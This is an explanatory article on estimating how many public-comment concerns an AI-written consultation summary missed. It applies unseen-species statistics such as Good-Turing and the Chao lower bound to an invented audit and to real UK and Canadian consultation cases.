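# Estimating how many concerns an AI summary missed with unseen-species statistics

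## What an auditor counts when a summary may have missed something

Governments and companies that invite public comments often receive more text than their staff can read. Many now use large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots, to summarize the comments. An auditor who suspects that a summary leaves something out can read a random sample of the comments, list the distinct concerns they raise and check which ones the summary includes. The sample will also miss some concerns, so the auditor has to estimate what is missing from it. Statisticians have methods for this, which were first used to study butterflies. These methods can give a lower limit on the number of concerns the summary missed, and an upper limit on how common a concern can be if the auditor never came across it. They usually cannot give a useful upper limit on the number of missed concerns.

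Sampling matters because officials may no longer read every response. Consult, a tool built by British civil servants, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government had earlier announced that Consult would soon run on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still review the themes.

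### From comments to a list

The corpus is the full set of comments that a model summarises, and a concern is a distinct point made in one or more of those comments. Government analysts mostly call concerns themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how one working system turns a corpus into a list of themes. The department, a British ministry, built the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI.

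The tool shuffles the responses to a question, splits them into batches and prompts an LLM to list the themes in each batch. It repeats this several times, reshuffling each time, so the same theme recurs in slightly different words. Further prompts merge the near-duplicates into a single list, each entry with a title and a description. Officials then read a random sample of responses alongside the list, and they can reword, merge, drop or add themes. Several LLM runs then vote on which of the approved themes each response contains. One consultation, on the rules for booking driving tests, had six questions with about 25,600 responses each. The process produced around 16 main themes per question, plus about 64 rare ones that the Department for Transport calls "golden insights".

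Lazar and Manuali (2024) observe in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that summarisation involves both selection and aggregation. A concern can therefore be lost by being left off the list or by being merged into a broader entry. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on where this happens in *Consult Evaluation*, which tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with 10 to 18 themes per question. Expert reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. Some of these labels were mistakes or were used for negative replies, but others marked a point missing from the list. The reviewers later found most of these missing points in a longer list that Consult had produced before the final condensing step. Officials had also edited the themes by hand, and afterwards felt they should have changed them less, so their edits may also have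 caused some of the losses.

### Three places where a view can drop out

Some views never enter the corpus because the people who hold them never write in. The Department for Transport warns that respondents select themselves, so a theme's frequency does not show what share of the public holds that view. For example, Canada consulted the public on its AI strategy in October 2025 and received over 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a report by ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry. Of the 3,132 who gave their organisation's location, 7.6% named Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. The consultation lasted 30 days, and Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. Organised campaigns can also increase the number of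 replies. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* notes that two campaign surveys greatly increased the number of answers to some questions in the British water review.

Other views reach the corpus, but the summary omits them. These are missed concerns, while the concerns the summary states are captured concerns. ISED used several LLMs to sort the Canadian answers into themes and subthemes, with people checking at several stages, and reports a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses. That figure measures only the sorting, and a tool that sorts well can still leave a concern out of the published summary.

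Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tried to measure the omissions directly. The study compared two six-sentence passages of the Canadian report with 2,496 English responses on education and skills and 2,757 on safety and public trust. Software extracted more than 2,200 key phrases from the responses on each topic. Only 13.2% of the education phrases and 18.2% of the trust phrases had a match in the summary, whereas roughly four-fifths of the summaries' phrases had a match in the responses. Mahajan takes this asymmetry as a sign of selective extraction. However, it is hard to know what match rate is too low, because six sentences cannot include 2,200 phrases and people can express one concern in dozens of ways.

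The same study scored each participant by how closely their text resembled the nearest summary sentence, and classed as excluded anyone more than one standard deviation below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that rule excludes about 16% of people, so the overall exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are close to what the definition alone would produce. The differences between groups are more informative. The rule excluded 88% of the 193 respondents who distrusted technology and its oversight, and none of the 503 who wrote about building public trust in AI. But it also excluded half of a group that the study labels "Trust through Transparency and Regulation", even though the official passage opens by tying trust to transparency, accountability and governance. A low similarity score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the summary omitted a concern, so an auditor counting omissions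 has to judge whether the summary states each concern.

The audit can also miss a concern that is in the corpus. The audit sample is the set of comments that the auditor draws at random and codes for the concerns they raise, and a concern that none of them raises is undiscovered. The Department for Transport gives its officials a calculator for the size of their review. In one example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, officials should start with 120 random responses to be 95% confident of seeing every theme. The calculation assumes that each theme occurs in at least 5% of responses. A concern in 1% of responses has about a 30% chance of being absent from a sample that size, and if the summary also omits it, the reviewers will not detect the omission.

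Comparing a summary with a human list has the same weakness. In a blind test on 11 questions, the Department for Transport's tool found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had listed. The count of 41 missed themes excludes any that both the tool and the analysts overlooked.

Sampling the corpus can address only concerns in the corpus that the summary or the audit missed. To learn about views that nobody submitted, an auditor would need outside evidence, such as a survey of the wider public.

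### Butterflies, ciphers and Shakespeare

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet returned to Britain after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya. He had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on, and he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher's estimate was 75. Adding and subtracting Corbet's counts in turn, as far as the species he caught 15 times, gives the same number:

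$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + 29 - \dots = 75$$

I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin set out the general method in 1956. Suppose that two years of trapping yield a given species $\lambda$ times on average, and that the catches are independent. The chance of catching none in the first two years and at least one in the next two is

$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda}) = e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + \frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots\right)$$

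The terms on the right, when multiplied out, are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice, three times and so on, with alternating signs. Adding these terms up over all species shows that the expected number of new species equals the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on. We can estimate this without knowing $\lambda$ for any species or how many species there are.

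Good had met a related problem during the Second World War, when he was Alan Turing's assistant at Bletchley Park and they worked on German Enigma ciphers. They wanted the probability that the next item would be of a kind they had never seen. Their answer, which Good published in 1953, depends on how many kinds have appeared exactly once. In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied the same family of methods to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different, and Efron and Thisted estimated that he knew at least that many more words that he never used.

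All of these methods use the rarest species in a sample to estimate how many were missed. A species seen only once could easily have been missed. If a sample has many such species, others about as rare were probably missed by chance. If nearly every species has been seen ten times, there is probably little left to find. The species seen twice help show how rare those seen once tend to be. Many species seen once and few seen twice suggest that there are many very rare species, most of which would not have appeared in the sample.

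In an audit, concerns correspond to species. The auditor counts mentions. A mention is one comment raising one concern, and it counts once even if the comment repeats the concern. A singleton is a concern that exactly one comment in the audit sample raises, and a doubleton is a concern that exactly two raise. The numbers of singletons and doubletons are written $Q_1$ and $Q_2$.

### An invented audit

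The example below is invented to show the arithmetic. A model summarizes 10,000 comments and lists 25 concerns. The auditor reads 400 of the comments, drawn at random, and records 900 mentions of 62 concerns.

| Invented data: concerns in the audit sample | Concerns | Mentions | Singletons ($Q_1$) | Doubletons ($Q_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured by the summary | 22 | 823 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed by the summary | 40 | 77 | 21 | 8 |
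| Total | 62 | 900 | 25 | 12 |

How good this summary is depends on whether the auditor counts concerns or mentions. It leaves out 40 of the 62 concerns the auditor found, nearly two-thirds, but those 40 account for less than 9% of the mentions. More than half of them are singletons, compared with 4 of the 22 captured concerns, which is roughly what one would expect if the model kept the common points and dropped the rare ones.

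The summary lists 25 concerns, but only 22 of them appear in the sample. The other three may be real but rare concerns that are missing from the sample, or the model may have invented them. The auditor cannot tell which from the sample alone, but might be able to by searching the other 9,600 comments for those three concerns.

The same ambiguity arises in real evaluations. In the Department for Transport's blind test, only half of the tool's themes matched one on the human list. The rest could be themes that the analysts overlooked, themes they thought too minor to list, or fabrications by the model, and the test did not distinguish between them. In the Canadian case, Mahajan classed three of the six sentences on education as inferred, meaning plausible but not directly stated by participants. One of these sentences is about equitable access to learning opportunities. ISED had asked respondents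 how to ensure equitable access to AI literacy, so the label may reflect a difference in wording more than an invention.

### Three quantities to estimate

The share of mentions left out is the fraction of all mentions in the corpus that belong to missed concerns. It is the easiest of the three to estimate, because the auditor only has to sample mentions and count those whose concern the summary doesn't state. In the invented audit, this was 77 of 900 mentions, or 8.6%. Turing and Good's method also estimates the share of mentions that belong to concerns absent from the sample.

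Counting the omitted concerns gives a point raised by one person the same weight as a point raised by a thousand. The auditor has already found 40, so if the coding is right, the total is 40 plus the number of concerns absent from both the summary and the sample. The numbers of concerns that appear exactly once (singletons) and exactly twice (doubletons) in the sample give a lower bound on the unseen part, known as the Chao bound. It is hard to go beyond that bound because the auditor has read 400 comments and wants to know about 9,600 more, which is 24 times the original effort. Fisher only had to predict what Corbet would find by repeating his original effort, and the alternating sum that worked for those butterflies becomes wildly unstable at 24 times the effort.

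The last quantity is the prevalence of the most common concern that the audit did not find, where prevalence is the share of comments in the corpus that raise a given concern. An official may care about this quantity most, because a concern raised by 300 commenters adds only one to a count of missed concerns, just as a concern raised by a single commenter does, yet overlooking it would be far more serious.

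Two summaries can omit the same number of mentions but very different numbers of concerns. In one imaginary corpus of 10,000 comments, the summary omits a single concern that 100 comments raise. In another corpus of the same size, the summary omits 100 concerns, each raised once, in a different comment. A random sample of 400 comments has about a 98% chance of exposing the single concern in the first corpus, but would expose only about four of the 100 concerns in the second, on average.

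## Measuring the share of opinion a summary leaves out

In the invented audit, the omitted share, meaning the fraction of mentions that belong to missed concerns, was 77 out of 900, or 8.6%.

This estimate is not too low just because the auditor has not come across every omitted concern. A random sample represents rare concerns fairly as a group, even though it misses most of them individually. Suppose the summary omits 500 concerns, each of which appears in only one comment. A sample of 400 comments out of 10,000 will contain about 20 of them, and those 20 mentions give the whole group its proper weight. The auditor can class every mention in the sample as stated or omitted, so the calculation needs no unseen-species method.

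The omitted share gives more weight to people who raise more concerns, so a submission with fifteen concerns counts fifteen times as much as a comment with one. An auditor can also report the share of comments that lost at least one concern, which can be very different. If the 77 omitted mentions come from 77 different comments, that share is 19% of the sample, but if they come from 11 comments with seven omitted concerns each, it is less than 3%.

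### Why the auditor should resample comments

The margin of error also differs between those two cases. The textbook formula for a proportion, applied to 77 out of 900, gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 6.7% to 10.4%. That formula treats the mentions as 900 independent draws. But the auditor drew 400 comments, and each comment brought all of its mentions with it. If comment $c$ contains $u_c$ mentions, of which $y_c$ are omitted, a better approximation is

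$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{900}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(y_c - 0.086\,u_c\right)^2}$$

The standard error is still about 0.9 points when the omitted mentions come from 77 comments of ordinary length, but it rises to about 2.4 points when they come from 11 comments with seven mentions each, and the interval then runs from roughly 4% to 13%. The error is larger because another random sample might easily contain 8 or 14 such comments, and each one changes the count by seven mentions.

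Bootstrapping gets the same result without a formula. The auditor draws 400 comments at random from the sample of 400, with replacement, so some comments appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn comment keeps all its mentions. The auditor recalculates the omitted share for each of a thousand such draws and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling individual mentions would separate those that came from the same comment and bring back the error in the textbook formula.

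This error can be large in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines tests of language models that ask several questions about the same passage. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, but raised it by only a tenth on another, RACE-H. The size of the increase depends on how similar the scores within a group are.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations that are closer to an audit, with about three texts per person. Resampling texts as if they were independent produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 92% of the time. Resampling whole people and adding one made-up person with one success and one failure brought this to about 95%. The added person matters most in small samples and when the proportion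 is close to 0 or 1. An auditor would need something like this adjustment if the summary omitted nothing in the sample, because every bootstrap sample would then also show zero omissions and the interval would shrink to a single point.

Anglin also tested a two-stage version, which resamples people and then resamples texts within each person. Its intervals were too wide when each person had only a few texts. An auditor has no reason to use this version, because an auditor records every concern in each coded comment rather than sampling among them.

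### How complete the auditor's own list is

The auditor may also want to know the missing mass, which is the share of mentions in the corpus that belong to concerns not on the list of 62. Turing and Good's method estimates it from the singletons. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why this works, but Good later forgot the details.

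Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short argument known as leave-one-out. Set aside one of the 900 mentions and pretend the auditor has not read it yet. Its concern would be new to the auditor only if no other mention in the sample shares it, in other words only if it is a singleton. Do this for each mention in turn, and the concern is new 25 times out of 900. The estimated chance that a further mention brings a new concern is therefore

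$$\frac{Q_1}{U} = \frac{25}{900} \approx 2.8\%$$

where $U$ is the number of mentions in the sample. The estimated sample coverage is the rest, 97.2%.

Strictly speaking, the auditor should set aside whole comments, since mentions arrive in groups. The answer is the same. A comment counts only once towards each concern, so removing it takes a concern off the list only if that concern is a singleton. To put this in symbols, suppose that a fraction $\pi_i$ of comments raise concern $i$ and that the auditor reads $T$ comments. The chance that none of them raises the concern is $(1-\pi_i)^T$. The expected number of singletons, divided by the expected number of mentions, is

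$$\frac{E[Q_1]}{E[U]} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i (1-\pi_i)^{T-1}}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after reading $T-1$ comments. So the estimate really applies to a sample of 399 comments instead of 400, which makes it very slightly too high. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2013), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, correct for this with the doubletons:

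$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{Q_1}{U}\cdot\frac{(T-1)Q_1}{(T-1)Q_1 + 2Q_2}$$

In the invented audit, the correction changes 2.78% to 2.77%.

The 97.2% coverage in an audit describes the auditor's list of concerns, not the summary. The calculation never uses the summary, so the figure would be the same whatever the summary contained. Adding the missing mass of 2.8% to the omitted share of 8.6% would count some concerns twice, because the omitted share already includes the omitted concerns that the auditor hasn't found yet.

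The auditor can, however, split the omitted share in two by applying the leave-one-out argument to the omitted concerns alone. The summary left out 21 of the 25 singletons, so about 2.3% of all mentions in the corpus belong to concerns absent from both the summary and the sample. The 40 omitted concerns that the auditor found make up 8.6% of the sample but only about 6.2% of mentions in the corpus.

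The gap arises because a sample overstates the frequency of the rare items it happens to contain (Lee and Böhme, 2025, *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*). For example, a concern raised in 10 of the 10,000 comments (0.1%) has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in a sample of 400. When it does appear, its average frequency in the sample is about 0.3%, three times the true figure. An auditor who finds a singleton should therefore not conclude that 1 in 400 commenters shares that concern.

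### How far off the missing mass could be

The Good-Turing estimate has very little bias. If the mentions are independent draws, the average error is at most $2/(n+1)$ for $n$ mentions. That is about 0.2 percentage points in the invented audit, and the real figure appears to be far smaller, based on the doubletons. Most of the error comes from chance in which mentions are drawn. Lee and Böhme cite proofs that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ or faster for any distribution, so halving the worst-case error takes about four times as many mentions.

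For a confidence interval, Chang and colleagues estimate the standard error as

$$\frac{\sqrt{Q_1 + 2Q_2}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{25+24}}{900} = \frac{7}{900} \approx 0.8\%$$

This gives a 95% interval from about 1.3% to 4.3% for the missing mass, so sample coverage is between about 96% and 99%. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation that can fail when singletons and doubletons are very scarce. Chang and colleagues tested it on simulated data from several kinds of distribution, using 5,000 samples for each setting. They got the best results by switching to an interval based on the Poisson distribution whenever $\sqrt{Q_1+2Q_2}$ was below 2. In the invented audit this value is 7, so the auditor can keep the simpler interval.

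Other formulas are guaranteed to hold for every distribution, but their intervals are very wide. The earliest, from 2000, would give the invented audit a margin of error of more than 200 percentage points. A 2024 formula would put the missing mass between zero and about 32%. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, guaranteed intervals of this type contained the true value close to 100% of the time, so they were wider than a 95% interval needs to be.

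Like the textbook formula for the omitted share, all of these intervals treat mentions as independent. If one long comment supplied ten of the 25 singletons, the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. The simple bootstrap does not work here because a singleton remains a singleton only if the bootstrap draws its comment exactly once. That has about a 37% chance, so the resampled data contain far too few singletons. The auditor can at least check how many comments the singletons come from.

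Lee and Böhme looked for a more accurate estimate. They proved that the expected missing mass equals an alternating sum of the expected numbers of singletons, doubletons, tripletons and so on, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows:

$$\frac{E[Q_1]}{n} - \frac{E[Q_2]}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{E[Q_3]}{\binom{n}{3}} - \dots$$

The Good-Turing estimate is the first term. Using all the terms removes almost all of the bias, but hardly affects accuracy because the bias was already so small. In a test with 100 equally common kinds and a sample of 100, the mean squared error was 0.00235 both with the first term alone and with all the terms.

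The same expected value can be written in many other ways, and each suggests a different estimator. Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a program that searches for the estimator with the lowest estimated error for a given sample. Across six artificial distributions, its mean squared error was about 80% of Good-Turing's. This improvement is worthwhile but modest, since cutting the squared error by 20% cuts the typical error by only about 10%. The squared error fell least, by 9% to 15%, on the most uneven distribution, where a few kinds are very common and many are rare, as may well be true of public comments. On a real dataset of speaking parts in Shakespeare's plays, the squared error fell by more than a quarter with a sample of 100, but by only about 2% with a sample of 500.

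For an audit the size of the invented example, the simple estimate is probably good enough. Reading more comments would help more than using a better formula. Checking the coding would too, since a few misjudged singletons could shift the result by as much as the program's average improvement.

### Do summaries leave out minority views?

To calculate the share of opinion a summary omits, someone has to code the comments, which takes time. Two recent studies instead scored how well each summary represented a person's whole response.

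*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset that contains 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions. Each then rated a summary for how well it represented that opinion and for three other qualities, and compared it with a second summary.

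These raters had not contributed any of the opinions being summarized, so a low rating could mean either that the model left out the rater's view or that nobody in the original group held it.

The researchers then asked general-purpose language models to do the same rating task. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4, and it was about 0.30 to 0.35 for how well a summary represented an opinion. An auditor therefore can't rely much on a chatbot's judgment of whether a summary is fair to a given comment. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did better, with a correlation of about 0.48, but it still disagreed with people a lot.

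They used this smaller model to score summaries by 18 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. This time it compared each summary with opinions that had gone into it. The models' overall averages were close together, ranging from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test how well summaries represented minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of those who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the AI question. Based on how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 is a little over half a point on the five-point scale participants used.

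The researchers also had software pick out opinions that were unusual for their group. These scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gaps.

The two definitions of a minority overlapped by less than 10%. Some people who thought they were in a minority had written something quite ordinary, such as being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data. Some opinions the software flagged were unusual only in their details, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary could reasonably leave out the kombucha and keep the broader point about AI helping with hobbies. The study is decent evidence that summaries tilt towards common views, but it does not show how many concerns they omitted.

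### Two versions of the Canadian audit

Mahajan's study of Canada's AI consultation has changed since its first version. In the April 2026 preprint, Mahajan computed the participants' similarity scores with an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. By these coverage scores, the summaries did worse than a baseline of randomly chosen participants' responses, by 9.1% on education and 8.0% on public trust, which suggests that the government could have represented people better by publishing a few of their responses at random.

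A later abstract of the paper, posted on The Living Library, a website about innovation in governance, no longer supports the claim that the summaries did worse than random text. It reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. Length matters because a longer text has more chances to resemble any given response. Matching the length exactly may explain why the result reversed, though the abstract does not discuss the earlier figure.

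The April abstract described the sample as 5,253 respondents. The later abstract corrects this to 5,253 records from 2,861 participants, because 2,392 people answered on both topics. Their scores on the two topics were correlated at 0.62, so the second topic is not a fully independent check on the first. Treating mentions from one comment as separate draws has the same problem.

The finding about critics held up. In April, the group that criticised educational technology had the highest exclusion rate on education, at 79%, and the group that distrusted technology and its oversight had the highest on public trust. The later abstract still shows low coverage concentrated in those two areas, while few or no responses in several better-covered areas fell below the threshold. It also reports that sentences taken directly from responses, within the same length limit, covered other people's responses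 better than the official summary did, including the worst-covered ones. Mahajan chose the sentences using one set of responses and tested them on another, so they were not simply tailored to the test. But they had the advantage of being selected for coverage, while the official summary also had to be readable.

These scores are hard to convert into a share of omitted opinion, partly because they depend on a response's length and style. In the April version, the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than the rest after adjusting for other features, and responses in an assertive style scored about 0.02 higher. A short comment such as "protect artists' copyright" might get a low score even if the summary covers copyright in full.

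The choice of embedding model also affects who counts as excluded. When Mahajan repeated the April analysis with two other models, the models' rankings of participants correlated at 0.67 to 0.86. Their classifications of people as excluded or not matched 86% to 91% of the time, but two unrelated methods that each excluded about 16% of people would match nearly three-quarters of the time by chance. The threshold has an even larger effect. On education, moving it from half a standard deviation below the average to two standard deviations below it cut the excluded share from 31.8% to 1.6%.

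The study also cannot separate the model's omissions from those of the officials who checked its work. ISED said it used its AI pipeline's output to draft the report, paraphrasing some of it and copying some word for word, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. An embedding score is probably most useful for finding comments worth reading. An auditor could start with the lowest-scoring responses and check whether the summary leaves out their points, while keeping the random sample for the estimate.

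### A small omitted share can hide most of the concerns

In the invented audit, captured concerns average 37 mentions in the sample, while omitted ones average fewer than two. A summary can therefore omit most concerns, as the audited one did, and still have a low omitted share if it includes the popular ones.

Microbiologists have the same problem when they survey microbes by their DNA. *Status of the Archaeal and Bacterial Census* uses two measures. One is Good's coverage, which is one minus the number of singletons divided by the number of DNA sequences. The other divides by the number of kinds instead. For the auditor's list, the first measure gives 97.2% and the second gives 60%, because 25 of the 62 concerns are singletons. Almost any further mention would match a concern already on the list, but many of the listed concerns came from a single comment.

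Dividing 62 by the sample coverage of 97.2% gives an estimate of about 64 concerns in total, which is probably too low. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes this formula, which works only if all concerns are about equally common. Here the undiscovered ones are likely to be much rarer than the rest, and the estimate is well below the Chao lower bound. The missing mass of 2.8% is roughly 600 mentions in the whole corpus, which could come from a few dozen concerns with many mentions each or from roughly 600 concerns raised by one person each.

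## A lower bound on the number of missed concerns

In the invented audit, concerns absent from both the summary and the sample make up about 2.3% of all mentions. The auditor cannot tell from 400 comments how many such concerns there are, but can calculate a minimum.

The calculation starts with the 21 missed concerns that appear in exactly one comment. By the leave-one-out argument, one more random comment would raise 21/400, or 0.0525, undiscovered missed concerns on average. The number of concerns needed to produce that rate depends on how common each one is, which the auditor doesn't know. But the undiscovered concerns should on average be no more common than the singletons, and the auditor can use the doubletons to estimate roughly how common the singletons are. If the auditor sets aside one of the 400 comments at random, it contains on average 2 × 8/400, or 0.04, missed concerns that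 appear in exactly one of the other 399. About 21 missed concerns appear in exactly one of those 399 comments, so their average prevalence is about 0.04/21, or 0.19%. There must be 27 or 28 undiscovered concerns if they are equally common, and more if they are rarer.

*Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity* uses this reasoning to explain a bound that the statistician Anne Chao proved by algebra in the 1980s.

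### The inequality behind the bound

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give the proof for data like an auditor's, which record only whether each sampled unit contains each species. As before, a fraction $\pi_i$ of comments raise concern $i$, and the auditor reads $T$ comments. Let $Q_0$ be the number of undiscovered concerns. The expected numbers of undiscovered concerns, singletons and doubletons are

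$$E[Q_0]=\sum_i(1-\pi_i)^T$$

$$E[Q_1]=\sum_i T\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{T-1}$$

$$E[Q_2]=\sum_i \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\pi_i^2(1-\pi_i)^{T-2}$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$:

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i b_i^2\Big)\ \ge\ \Big(\sum_i a_ib_i\Big)^2$$

Take $a_i=(1-\pi_i)^{T/2}$ and $b_i=\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{T/2-1}$. The sum of the $a_i^2$ is then $E[Q_0]$, and the other two sums are $E[Q_2]$ and $E[Q_1]$ without their constant factors. Putting the constants back and rearranging gives

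$$E[Q_0]\ \ge\ \frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{E[Q_1]^2}{2\,E[Q_2]}$$

The auditor replaces the expected values with the observed counts. Ecologists call the result Chao2.

A related formula, Chao1, applies when researchers draw individuals one at a time and count how many belong to each species. It has the same form, with the number of individuals in place of $T$. The two formulas give almost the same answer for the invented audit because the auditor counts each concern only once per comment, but they can differ a lot if the auditor counts repetitions. Suppose four of the 21 missed singletons come from people who made their point twice. Counting repetitions would make these four doubletons, leaving 17 singletons and 12 doubletons. The Chao1 bound would then fall from 27.5 to about 12, although no additional person had raised any of the concerns.

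Dividing by the number of doubletons makes the bound jumpy when there are few of them, and impossible to calculate when there are none. Gotelli and Colwell (2011), in *Estimating species richness*, give a form that corrects for bias in small samples and always works:

$$\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1(Q_1-1)}{2(Q_2+1)}$$

### Applying the bound to missed concerns

With 21 singletons and 8 doubletons, the standard formula gives

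$$\frac{399}{400}\cdot\frac{21^2}{2\times 8}\approx 27.5$$

The auditor has already found 40 missed concerns, so the summary missed at least about 67. The small-sample form gives 23.3 undiscovered concerns, for a total of about 63.

The summary lists 25 concerns, so it captured at most 25. If it missed at least 67, it includes at most about 27% of the concerns in the corpus.

An auditor can apply the formula to missed concerns alone because the model wrote the summary before the auditor drew the sample. Every concern in the corpus, discovered or not, was already either captured or missed, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds for any fixed set of concerns. The formula would not be valid for a summary that officials revised after seeing the sample. If they added the eight missed doubletons, for example, the missed concerns would include 21 singletons and no doubletons. The small-sample form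 would then estimate about 209 undiscovered missed concerns, even though the revision had not changed which undiscovered concerns were missed. An auditor should therefore use the original summary for the estimate, even if officials have since improved it.

For the captured concerns, with four singletons and four doubletons, the bound is 2.0. That fits the three concerns that the summary lists and the sample lacks, if all three are real. Adding the two bounds gives 29.5 undiscovered concerns overall, whereas the formula gives only 26.0 when applied to all 25 singletons and 12 doubletons together. Splitting the data can never lower the total. If one group has $a$ singletons and $b$ doubletons and the other has $c$ and $d$, then

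$$\frac{a^2}{b}+\frac{c^2}{d}-\frac{(a+c)^2}{b+d}=\frac{(ad-bc)^2}{bd(b+d)}$$

The right-hand side is a square divided by positive numbers, so it is never negative. It is zero only when both groups have the same ratio of singletons to doubletons. Here the ratio is 2.6 for missed concerns and 1 for captured ones. This suggests that the missed concerns are rarer, a difference that pooling the two groups hides.

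In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) argues that if two expeditions visit places with no species in common, their separate predictions of new species should add up to the prediction for both combined. The alternating sum that worked for Corbet's butterflies has this property, but the Chao bound does not.

An auditor could abuse this by splitting the data again and again. Suppose a coin toss put 11 of the missed singletons and 3 of the doubletons in one group, and the other 10 and 5 in another. The floor would rise from 27.5 to 30.1 for no reason. A split needs a justification that the auditor had before counting, such as the question of what this summary missed. (The guarantee also applies only to the standard formula. The small-sample form can fall when the auditor splits the data.)

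*A generalization of Chao's estimator for covariate information* (2013) takes a more systematic approach, fitting a regression model to the cases seen once or twice using their other known characteristics. If those characteristics fully explain why some cases are harder to find than others, the estimate approaches the true total as the data grow. Whether the summary captured a concern is one such characteristic, though it is unlikely to explain all the differences in how hard concerns are to find.

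### When the floor is close to the true number

The inequality becomes an equality when all concerns are equally common. In practice, only the rare concerns need to be about equally common, because a concern that hundreds of people raise will almost certainly appear in more than two sampled comments and so barely affects the calculation.

Two invented corpora of 10,000 comments each show how far the number of undiscovered missed concerns can exceed the floor. In the even corpus, the summary misses 58 concerns, each raised by 19 comments. In the uneven corpus, it misses 30 concerns raised by 50 comments each and 325 raised by one comment each. A random sample of 400 comments from either corpus would contain, on average, about 21 missed singletons and 8 missed doubletons, so the floor would be about the same. But the sample would leave about 27 missed concerns undiscovered in the even corpus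 and about 316 in the uneven one. Public comments may often be closer to the uneven corpus, since many people write about circumstances that nobody else shares.

The bound does not require concerns to appear independently of one another within a comment, because the proof only adds up expected values. It also holds if the auditor sometimes overlooks a concern, because $\pi_i$ then becomes the chance that a comment raises the concern and the auditor notices it. Recording one concern as two is more damaging. If two of the 21 missed singletons were the same point in different words, the bound would fall from 27.5 to 20. The proof also assumes that comments are drawn independently, so sampling without replacement calls for a small correction.

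*Knowing when to stop* (2025) estimates how much of the Gregorian chant repertoire existing catalogues cover. It uses the Chao bound because it is conservative and so less likely to exaggerate the value of further cataloguing. A minimum for the number of chants left to catalogue also gives a maximum for how complete the catalogues are. In the same way, the auditor can say that the 40 missed concerns found so far are at most about 59% of the total.

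### The floor is itself an estimate

The inequality is certain for expected counts, but the auditor has only one sample. Another 400 comments might contain 17 missed singletons or 25. Chao and Colwell give an approximate variance for the estimate. Leaving out factors of $(T-1)/T$, which are almost exactly 1 here, it is

$$Q_2\left[\frac14\left(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\right)^4+\left(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\right)^3+\frac12\left(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\right)^2\right]$$

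For the missed concerns, the standard error is about 16, more than half of the estimate. The usual confidence interval assumes that the logarithm of the number of undiscovered concerns follows a bell curve, which keeps the lower limit above zero. This gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 11 undiscovered concerns. The auditor can therefore be reasonably confident that the summary missed at least 51 concerns, while the best estimate of the minimum is 67.

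The two-sided 95% interval for the lower bound runs from about 9 to 81 undiscovered concerns. The true number can be higher than 81, and in the uneven corpus it is almost four times as high.

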